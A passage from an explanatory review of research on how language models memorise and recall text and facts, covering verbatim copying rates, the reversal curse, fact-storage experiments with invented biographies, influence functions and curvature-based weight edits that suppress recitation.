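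Between 7% and 15% of the text in the average answer consisted of such strings, depending on the model. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. The longest matches included 1,170 characters from a Wikipedia article on black holes and 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing. The average for encyclopedia articles was over 27%, while half of the short stories had no match.

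A match of 50 characters can be a stock phrase, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", so the team ran two comparisons. The first compared the models' texts with stories and explanations that people had written in response to the same requests. The human texts overlapped less with the web. Film reviews were an exception because some people had plagiarised. Of the 135 human reviews with an overlap of at least 80%, 122 were copies of other reviews. In the second, the models wrote news articles about real events from before and after the end of their training data. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Stock phrases would be about as common in both sets, so memorised text probably accounts for much of the difference.

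An instruction not to reproduce existing text lowered the Llama models' average overlap from about 16% to 6%, but models given this instruction still occasionally copied strings of 600 to 700 characters. All of these models date from 2024, and the rates may differ for the newer models their developers have since released.

These rates cannot show how much text a model has stored. Aerni and colleagues measured the share of a model's output that matches existing text, whereas extraction tests measure the share of the training data that a model can reproduce. A model that had memorised only one sentence would have a high copying rate if it added that sentence to every answer, and one that had memorised many books would rarely copy from them if its users only wanted help with arithmetic. Instructions or filters can therefore reduce copying in ordinary use without removing the stored text from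 the weights.

Whether those weights legally contain a copy is a separate question, which Lemley and Cooper (2026) discuss in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. Copyright law has not had to decide before whether information that might or might not produce a work counts as a copy of it. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures. US courts have not yet faced the question. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits, and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. This is narrower than the technical definition of memorisation, which allows for reconstruction by any means. Under the functional test, Llama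 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter*, but a model that needs a thousand tries to produce each sentence of a book probably would not contain a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper find the approach unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Models may produce exact copies of training text in different ways. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2025) sorted the passages that Pythia models could complete into three classes. Each passage had 64 tokens, and the model had to produce the second half after seeing the first.

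Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences and verses from the Bible. "Ozymandias" would belong here. Reconstruction covers passages that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that has learned to count in this notation can continue the list without having seen it. Recollection covers all the other passages the model completed, which are neither common nor obviously patterned. Many of these were legal or religious texts. The researchers suspect that the model had learned how a rarer version of a text, such as an unusual translation of a prayer, differs slightly from the common one. It might then need to store only the differences, because it already knows most of the wording.

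Recitation made up most of the completed passages at every model size. Recollection's share grew fastest, from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest, which had 12 billion parameters. Reconstruction's share barely changed, presumably because even a small model can learn to count and repeat.

To test whether the classes were useful, Prashanth and colleagues tried to predict which passages a model would memorise. Separate statistical models for the three classes predicted this better overall than a single model for all passages, though they produced many false alarms for recollection. An unusual opening made recitation and recollection more likely, probably because it had only ever led to one continuation, but it had no such effect on reconstruction. Once a passage had more than five duplicates, further copies had little effect on whether it was memorised, whereas Carlini and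 colleagues had found that memorisation rose steadily up to hundreds of copies. The two results may be compatible, because Prashanth and colleagues also took into account how well the model predicted each passage, which repetition improves.

The boundary between reconstruction and recollection is rough. The sorting program detected only repetition and counting, and much of the code it classed as recollection followed other templates. Some of the supposed recollection is therefore probably reconstruction.

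### Passages removed from the training data

Retraining a model without a passage tests more directly whether the model needed to see that passage in training to reproduce it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They found 50-token passages that a model could complete from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages.

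The training data still contained near-copies of many passages, with small differences in wording or layout, so most of this 40% was not generalisation in any strong sense. When the researchers used stricter filters, which also deleted text that shared a shorter run of tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which set out to replicate the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, reports that many of the passages this model could complete were licences and other boilerplate, the kind of text that exists in many slightly different versions.

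A model could work out some of the remaining completions by counting or continuing a pattern. The 1% is only a rough measure of this generalisation, because a strict filter may also delete similar lists from which the model would have learned the pattern, and it can miss some shorter fragments.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can complete a target text exactly after further training on fragments of it. In their training sets, no document shared a run of more than a chosen number of tokens with the target. The information still came from the target, since preparing such fragments requires knowing the whole text, but a search for long matching strings would not find the target in the training data.

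### Passages that appear once

Repetition in training data can be hard to spot. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) examined passages that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could complete even though they seemed to be very rare in its training data. Just over half were templates whose variable parts appeared in the prompt. Another 21% differed only slightly from other text in the data, for instance in spacing or punctuation. The rest continued a sequence or combined common patterns. In some cases, a version of the model saved before training reached the passage could already complete it.

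The researchers then inserted new passages once into the training data of Pythia models and tested how much the models could reproduce. With 128 examples in each training step, the larger model reproduced an average of only 12 consecutive tokens. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the passages, it reproduced five. Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per step, which further reduces the effect of each one. Models of this size are therefore very unlikely to memorise a long, arbitrary passage from a single exposure, but the experiment does not show whether this is true of much larger models.

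Even so, a single exposure can leave a trace of a passage that the model cannot recite. The essay *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a similar test on OLMo-2 7B. After one exposure, the model's loss on the inserted text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps. It then rose slightly and stayed at about 2.50 to 2.55 over the following steps, while the loss of a model that had not seen the text stayed near its original level. Potts compares language models to a palimpsest, a manuscript on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing.

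### How general ability helps recitation

Huang and colleagues found that a model memorised more as it got better at predicting new text, so memorising and generalising do not simply compete. They inserted the same passages repeatedly at different points in the model's training, so its size stayed constant while its general ability improved. Later versions memorised longer stretches. They usually memorised normal English better than shuffled tokens, as expected, because a model that knows English has less to store for each token. But the later versions also improved on the shuffled text, where grammar is of little use, so training apparently makes a model better at storing arbitrary strings too.

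Huang and colleagues next tested which words in a recited passage depend on the prompt. A model computes internal values for each token in a prompt. The researchers replaced the values for one token with values from random text and checked whether the model still produced the next word of the passage. Some words changed, but others did not, and the researchers concluded that the model produced the unchanged words by ordinary prediction. This conclusion is less secure than the first, because by that point the model could also use the words it had just recited, and those might have been enough to retrieve the next one from memory.

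They also tested methods meant to make a model forget a particular text. These methods often failed to remove the text and made the model worse in general. This fits their view that recitation relies on the same abilities as other writing, although a crude method could do similar damage even if recitation relied on separate abilities.

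## Experiments on how models store and recall facts

A model that can recite a sentence cannot always answer a question about it. Suppose the training text includes "Shelley wrote 'Ozymandias'". To recite this, a model only has to produce the title after "Shelley wrote". To use the fact, it must also give the title when asked in different words or in French, and name the author when given the title. Each of these requests is further from the training sentence than the last, so together they test how far the model generalises from one stored fact.

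Most of the experiments below use invented facts, because a correct answer about a famous fact may simply be a memorised answer to the same question.

### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer at random, so none could be worked out from the others. A sixth attribute, the city where the person worked, was the location of the employer's headquarters. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

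The researchers trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies. They then trained the models further (fine-tuned them) on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach a model what the questions meant, but the model could learn the test answers only from the biographies.

| Biographies of each person in training | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
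|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five in different words, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five in the same words, in random orders | 70% |
| Five in different words, in random orders | 96.6% |

A model trained on one biography per person could predict the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy when it was given the preceding text. It still failed most of the questions, and neither a larger model nor more training solved the problem. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but it answered only 33% of those questions correctly.

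To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal values. With a single, fixed biography per person, a probe could identify the employer about 2% of the time after the model had processed only the name. It succeeded only just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding text, as if it had learned that someone born on a certain date who went to a certain university works at Meta. A question containing only the name lacks those cues. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could identify all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the model had processed the name, which was the only cue that stayed the same across the versions.

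Models can also transfer this way of storing facts from one group of people to another. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrities did not have this effect.

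Varied wording mattered most when the model was trained on the questions after the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. They compare the model to a pupil who studies past exam papers, because it learned facts from the questions first and only later connected them to the biographies.

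These models were much smaller than current ones. However, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the biographies, cites earlier evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large models do.

### How many facts fit in a model

The facts in each biography amount to about 47 bits, enough to specify a birth date from 67,200 possibilities, a birth city from 200, a university from 300, a subject from 100 and an employer from 263. The work city adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

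In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) compared such totals with what trained models had learned, and estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 124 million parameters could store the attributes of roughly five million people. They roughly estimated that a model with seven billion parameters could store more facts than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

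A model stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk", capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 appearances each. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

The 2 bits are not directly comparable with the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured on random strings. In the main biography experiments, the program generated new wording each time a person appeared, so a model gained little from memorising any one version and benefited mainly from storing the content that all the versions shared.

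### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A, even when its training text states the fact in varied wording. Researchers named this failure the reversal curse in 2023.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote each fact in 30 ways but always kept the name and the description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the correct name for 96.7% of descriptions but the correct description for 0.1% of names. When the name came first, it gave the correct description for 50.0% of names but the correct name for 0.0% of descriptions. In this last test, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

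The researchers found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parents it had correctly named, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on.

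The models had the logic needed to reverse a statement. GPT-4 could easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contained "A is B". The models had difficulty when the fact was stored in their weights and they had to recall it in the opposite direction from the one they had learned.

A true statement may not hold in reverse. For example, "A cat is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a cat. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a valid test as one that uses the inverse of a relation, such as "child of" for "parent of", instead of just swapping the two names.

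### What causes the curse, and what reduces it

The most direct explanation is next-token prediction. A sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington trains a model to predict the film from the name, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found early support for this. GLM, trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero.

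More data alone is unlikely to solve the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, so plenty will appear in only one order. Its remedy was to train on each text a second time with the words in reverse order but names intact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, later tested whether such remedies teach a model to reverse facts or just give it a second set of facts to store. They compared ordinary next-token training with methods in which a model fills in blanks. The training data gave most facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but gave the test facts in only one. Models given ordinary training scored near zero on reversals. On invented celebrities, a BERT model trained to fill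 in blanks scored 86.4%, and Gemma 3 4B, trained with a blanked copy before each full sentence, scored 45.0%.

But both scores fell to zero if the training program never blanked out the name that came first in a fact. Filling in the blank in "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" already requires the model to predict the director's name from the film's title, so the test question is mostly a rewording of that task.

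Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal values for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and the researchers could not find a consistent step from one to the other using a simple classifier. They concluded that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though they could not rule out a more complicated link that the classifier would miss.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got language models to reverse some facts without adding reversed facts to the training data. They first studied a single-layer network. When many sets of weights fit the training data, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards a particular simple one. If the data contKains only forward facts, that solution gives every candidate answer the same score on a reverse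 question. They proved that adding statements of the form "A is A" gives the correct candidate the highest score, assuming the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

They then fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 invented couples. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from zero to about 50%. It reached nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only about 10% for names of three tokens. Extra statements of the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked, but "The name of Alice is Alice" did not.

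This result is less surprising because the successful statement already contains the reverse relation and the right answer. The model only had to treat "Bob" and "Alice's husband" as the same person, but it still often failed, partly because it also learned the shortcut of answering with the name in the question.

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) conjecture that the underlying cause of the curse is that language models represent the same concept inconsistently and mix it up with other concepts. A model that learned a fact from a sentence with Alice as its subject might then fail to connect that fact with Alice as the answer to a question. They report that a model designed to predict internal representations overcame the curse without reversed training data.

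No remedy has fully solved the reversal curse. Diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens in any order, are less affected, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes recent findings that they still show it to some degree. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) works around the problem by reversing the question. To find a parent's child, its method takes a list of candidate children and has a model score the parent for each one. This is more accurate than scoring the children directly, so information that a model cannot produce in one direction may still be available in the other.

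### Rote learning followed by a few questions

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to use facts it has memorised in only one wording. The biographies might suggest that it needs to see each fact in many wordings first. They made models memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The aim was for the models to learn that [X] meant "mother" and apply this to the other pairs.

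The team used five relations, including authors, capitals and mothers, with 100 facts for each. In the main experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the facts 20 times, then once on 50 facts per relation using a single question wording. For the other facts, the average probability of the correct answer to that question rose from 0.18 to 0.79. With new wordings, it rose only from zero to 0.17, although the most probable answer was correct 76% of the time. With two training wordings, this accuracy was 93%.

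Results for the author facts show how the two stages interact:

| Passes in the rote stage | Facts in the second stage | Accuracy with the taught wording | Accuracy with new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 50 | 94% | 89% |
| 20 | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 76% |

In the last row, the model saw one fact with one meaningful prompt, repeated over eight passes, and could then answer questions about the other 99. In the first row, it had not memorised the facts well enough to recall them, even though it trained on 50 meaningful examples.

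The models, which had already learned German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese before the experiment, also answered questions in those languages after fine-tuning in English alone. The probability of the correct answer was highest in English, followed by Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese. The example given uses facts about people's names, which stay the same in German, so it mainly tests whether the model recognises the relation in another language.

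The improvement was smaller when the task required more than a new wording. For the "mother" relation, the team taught the model reverse questions for some of the facts and tested it on reverse questions for the others. Accuracy rose from zero to 26%, compared with 100% when the original fact was in the prompt. On questions that combined two facts, accuracy stayed at 14% through 15 rote passes and reached 36% after 20.

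These results suggest that memorising and generalising are not simply opposed, because more thorough memorisation led to better performance on new questions. They are consistent with Bayat and colleagues' finding that memorising exceptions kept a network from learning the right pattern, because random pairs of names contain no pattern to learn.

They can also be reconciled with the failure of the single biographies. In the rote stage, the second name always directly follows the first name and the token, with no birth date or university in between for the model to use as a cue. Wu and colleagues also started with models already trained on large amounts of varied text, which may have helped in the same way as the celebrity biographies. Ordinary fine-tuning with ten question wordings reached about the same accuracy as their method, around 90%, but used twice as many training tokens.

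The stored pairs had little fixed meaning. For 50 of the mother-and-child pairs, the team fine-tuned the model on false statements that one person in the pair was abusing the other. The model then applied the accusation to the remaining 50 pairs, but it could still answer the original questions about mothers.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may lack the fact or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia meant to be hard to guess.

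To test whether a model had stored, or encoded, a fact, the researchers gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appeared. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a direct question about it. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two in reverse. They ran each test eight times and required more than half of the gradable answers to be correct. They also repeated the questions with "thinking", in which the model generates intermediate text before it answers.

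| Type of fact | Completed in its original context? | All four questions answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since succeeded by newer models, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the model with one billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

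The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it has to pass all four questions to count as knowing a fact. If it passed each question 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all four only 75% of the time. The tests cover only facts from Wikipedia, so encoding rates may be lower for more obscure facts.

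Comparisons between groups of facts are more reliable, because the same rules apply to both groups. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. This fits the biography results, since people write about popular subjects in a wider variety of ways.

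Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but cannot always retrieve it. However, a model could pick the right option by checking each candidate in the direction it has stored, as in *Distilling Directional Verification*, so success at multiple choice doesn't rule out separate entries for the two directions.

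Thinking enabled models built for it to recall 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions needed no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine percentage points to two.

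### The stored part and the general part

The stored part of a factual answer is the link between a particular subject and its value. A model has to memorise that Anya Briar Forger works at Meta, because it cannot infer her employer or her birthday from facts about other people. It does not need to memorise separately that she works in Menlo Park, because it can learn from other people that Meta's employees work there. The 263 links between employers and cities are enough for all 100,000 people.

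A model's ability to recognise what a question asks generalises across facts. One fact paired with one question was enough for a Qwen model to answer questions about 99 other facts it had stored, but only because it had already learned what such questions mean in English. The way a model attaches facts to names also generalises in part, because practice with the celebrities made other people's facts easier to retrieve. Recalling a fact in reverse depends more on how the fact was stored, since models usually need training that predicts the answer in the new direction.

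Under the definition based on removing training data, a fact falls between a recited text and a style. To remove the fact that Shelley wrote "Ozymandias", a program would have to recognise that statement in any wording, but not Shelley's style. The experiments suggest that facts fall in between because a model combines a memorised link with a general ability to use it.

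## Studies that compare recall and reasoning in one model

Most experiments on memorisation test one kind of task, such as reciting a passage or recalling a fact. To learn whether different tasks lie on one scale, researchers have to compare them in the same model. Some have counted related phrases in the training data or estimated which training documents affect an answer. Others have removed parts of a model's weights or given models increasingly unfamiliar problems. Factual recall generally appears closer to recitation than logical reasoning does, but the results for arithmetic conflict.

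### Counting related phrases in the training data

A model that relies on recall should be more confident in an answer if the question and the answer often appeared together in its training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues tested this in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024), using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They gave the models trivia questions, school mathematics problems, translations of European languages and a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

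The researchers paired phrases from each question with phrases of similar meaning from the correct answer, then searched the training data for documents that contained both. For a question phrase a and an answer phrase b, they estimated

P(b given a) = documents containing both a and b ÷ occurrences of a

Suppose, as an invented example, that "wrote Ozymandias" occurs 1,000 times in the training data and that 900 documents contain both this phrase and "Percy Shelley". The estimate is then 900/1,000, or 0.9. The researchers compared such estimates with the probabilities that the model gave to the same answer phrases, using rank correlation, which is 1 if the phrase pairs fall in the same order on both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

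Wang and colleagues call this distributional memorisation. It is high when the model is most confident of the most common pairings. Counterfactual memorisation, by contrast, tends to fall as the number of copies of a text increases.

The correlation was highest for trivia, at more than 0.35. It exceeded 0.25 for exam questions that mainly required knowledge. For exam questions that required reasoning, it was lower when the researchers used three-word phrases but about the same when they used five-word phrases. They found no significant correlation for translation or mathematics. In larger models, the correlation was stronger for trivia and weaker for the exam.

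Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of this correlation, so a model that guessed at random would appear to generalise. This seriously weakens the mathematics result, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. The translation result is more informative. The models translated better when the training data contained more related phrase pairs, but their confidence in individual phrases did not correlate with how often those pairs appeared. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that no training document contained. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models transfer translation skills from one language to another.

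The team also had GPT-4o reword the instructions for trivia and mathematics, making some versions more similar to the training data and others less similar. One OLMo model answered 29% of the trivia questions correctly with the more similar wording and 10% with the less similar wording. On mathematics it did slightly better with the less similar wording (7.9% against 6.3%). For one of the Pythia models, the wording made almost no difference to trivia (23.5% against 23.2%), so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that the two tasks benefit from different kinds of prompt.

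### Tracing an answer to training documents

Counts do not show which documents a model learned an answer from. An influence function estimates the effect of a single document without retraining the model. It calculates how the weights would shift if training had given the document slightly more importance, and how that shift would change the answer:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

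Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the model's answer. ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each weight. H is the curvature of the loss over the training data, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

Suppose a model has a single weight, the document pushes it upwards with a force of 2, and the curvature is 4. The weight moves in proportion to 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If raising the weight by one unit raises the answer's log-probability by 3, the influence is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. If the curvature were 0.5, the same push would move the weight eight times as far.

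In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics questions, and estimated the influence of five million training documents on each answer. The mathematics questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines and linear equations.

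The researchers found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. Some of the documents that contained answers were in Spanish or Portuguese. A document's influence on one factual answer was usually unrelated to its influence on another.

For mathematics, a document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers. Many of these documents explained how to find a slope or contained a program for it. Such documents were among the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. The researchers found the answer to a mathematics question among the top 500 documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Some of the answers were in the data, however. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums,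 the researchers found results of individual steps in lower-ranked documents.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combined procedures from many documents instead of retrieving stored solutions. They also wrote questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning, and the influence scores for these mostly did not correlate. However, some of the correlation between real problems came from shared formatting. The five million documents were only a sample of the training data, so they may not have included influential documents that contained the exact answers. This is less likely for small sums, which are common, than for unusual problems.

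In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated at the top of the ranking for mathematics than for facts. This was unexpected, because if each fact depends on a few specific documents, those documents should account for most of the influence. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. They add that noise could explain the result, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was irrelevant to it.

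### Why general abilities have higher curvature

The weight-removal study by Merullo and colleagues is also based on the curvature in the influence formula. A model's loss depends on all its weights, and training brings the weights to a low point in the loss. The curvature in a given direction measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move that way from the low point. A small step δ in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hδ².

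On a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change to the weights involved spoils the recitation. Earlier researchers therefore associated memorisation with high curvature. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts and found that memorisation was associated with low curvature.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A model uses one direction to recite only one of 10,000 passages. The direction's curvature is 100 on that passage and zero on the others, so its average is 0.01. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 on every passage, so its average is 1. The grammar direction is a hundred times more curved on average, even though it is less curved on the recited passage. Merullo and colleagues describe the directions for individual passages as largely cancelling out. More exactly, averaging dilutes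 their curvature, because the measure used is never negative.

### Removing the least curved parts of a model

If recitation depends on directions with low average curvature, removing those directions should stop it without much damage to general abilities. Merullo and colleagues did this to OLMo-2 7B in four steps:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each weight matrix they studied, they recorded the values going in, a, and the gradients coming back to its output, g.
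2. They averaged the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ over the text to get two smaller matrices, A and G. Together these approximate the curvature for every direction in the weight matrix.
3. They split A and G into their characteristic directions, each of which has a strength. An output direction from G paired with an input direction from A gives one component of the weight matrix. Its curvature is the product of the two strengths, and the original matrix is a weighted sum of all the components.
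4. They kept the most curved components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if the strengths are 4 and 1 in G and 3 and 1 in A, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 20, so the first component alone makes up 60%, and the edit would delete the other three.

The researchers edited three of the model's 32 layers. They used passages known to be memorised to choose the layers and the 60% threshold, but selected the components to remove by curvature alone. The share of passages completed exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for training data that the original model could recite, and from 99.9% to 16.1% for famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings. An existing method that learns to suppress a given list of texts reduced recitation of the quotations only to 60%. The edit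 also raised the model's loss on ordinary held-out text by about 0.26 bits per token.

The same method worked on an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels randomised. After editing, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of the images with randomised labels, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently learned the general pattern as well as the exceptions, much as the house-price model could still use floor area if someone deleted its address weights.

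### What the edited language model could still do

Merullo and colleagues then compared the edited and original language models on a range of tasks. The table gives the edited model's accuracy as a percentage of the original's.

| Task | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts recalled from the weights | 74–86% |
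| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The original model's internal values showed a similar order. At one layer, memorised passages activated the less curved half of the components 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did. Arithmetic problems resembled memorised passages in this respect, while logic problems resembled ordinary text.

In one word problem, the edit left the model's reasoning intact but damaged its arithmetic. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model worked out that Charleston had 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, and both wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original gave the correct total of 260, but the edited model gave 220.

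The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable, because a model can score higher by guessing on some tasks than on others. On a test of true-or-false logical expressions, the original model scored 76.4% and the edited model scored 81.2%, so performance on this test clearly survived the edit. If the edit had destroyed this ability, the model would still have scored 50% by guessing and would appear to retain 65% of its accuracy.

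Scores above 100% are weaker evidence that reasoning improved. In an example that Merullo and colleagues present as an improvement, the original model gets the value of a logical expression wrong and the edited model gets it right, but only because two mistakes happen to give the right answer. The edited model repeats the original's error in evaluating "not true", then combines the parts of the expression in the wrong order.

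### Why arithmetic suffered more than facts

Judging by the edit, arithmetic is closer to recitation than factual recall is. One might expect arithmetic to survive the edit better than facts, because it follows rules, whereas a model has to store facts one by one. The studies of training data also suggest that it would, since Ruis and colleagues traced arithmetic to general procedures.

The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Ruis and colleagues estimated influence on a complete worked answer, in which most of the words set out the method. The sheep problem suggests that the method and the calculation can depend on different parts of a model. A model could learn to lay out a problem from many kinds of documents and still rely on narrow components to add the numbers.

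The difference between facts and mathematics is also small in places, since the lowest factual score and the highest mathematics score are both about 74%. Longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that got each calculation right 90% of the time would solve only 66% of problems that needed four calculations. Problem length cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy on single sums with two-digit numbers also fell considerably. On a separate test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a much larger loss than those in the table.

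Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised particular sums, or may calculate with precise components it rarely uses for anything else. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, compares memorising sums to the way people learn multiplication tables. Earlier research supports more than one view. Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", while Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that models use trigonometry to add.

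The edit cannot settle this, because average curvature measures how much a component matters across ordinary text. Most web pages contain few sums, so even a component that could add any two numbers would have low average curvature. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a network that had grokked modular addition would probably rank low in a large language model for the same reason. One test would be to calculate the curvature from text full of varied sums. Components that implemented a general method should then rank high, while those that stored individual sums should still rank low.

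### Whether fragility shows memorisation

How widely a model uses a component also seems to affect how well it recalls facts after the edit. Accuracy on common relations, such as the largest city in a country, changed little, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Both kinds of fact have to be memorised, so the distinction between memorising and generalising does not explain why one was more fragile.

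The edit affected some recited texts more than others. In Merullo and colleagues' sample outputs, the edited model could no longer continue the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, but it still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. The preamble may have survived because it appears in so many documents. That would mean the edit is least effective on the texts a model has seen most often, though a single example is not enough to establish this.

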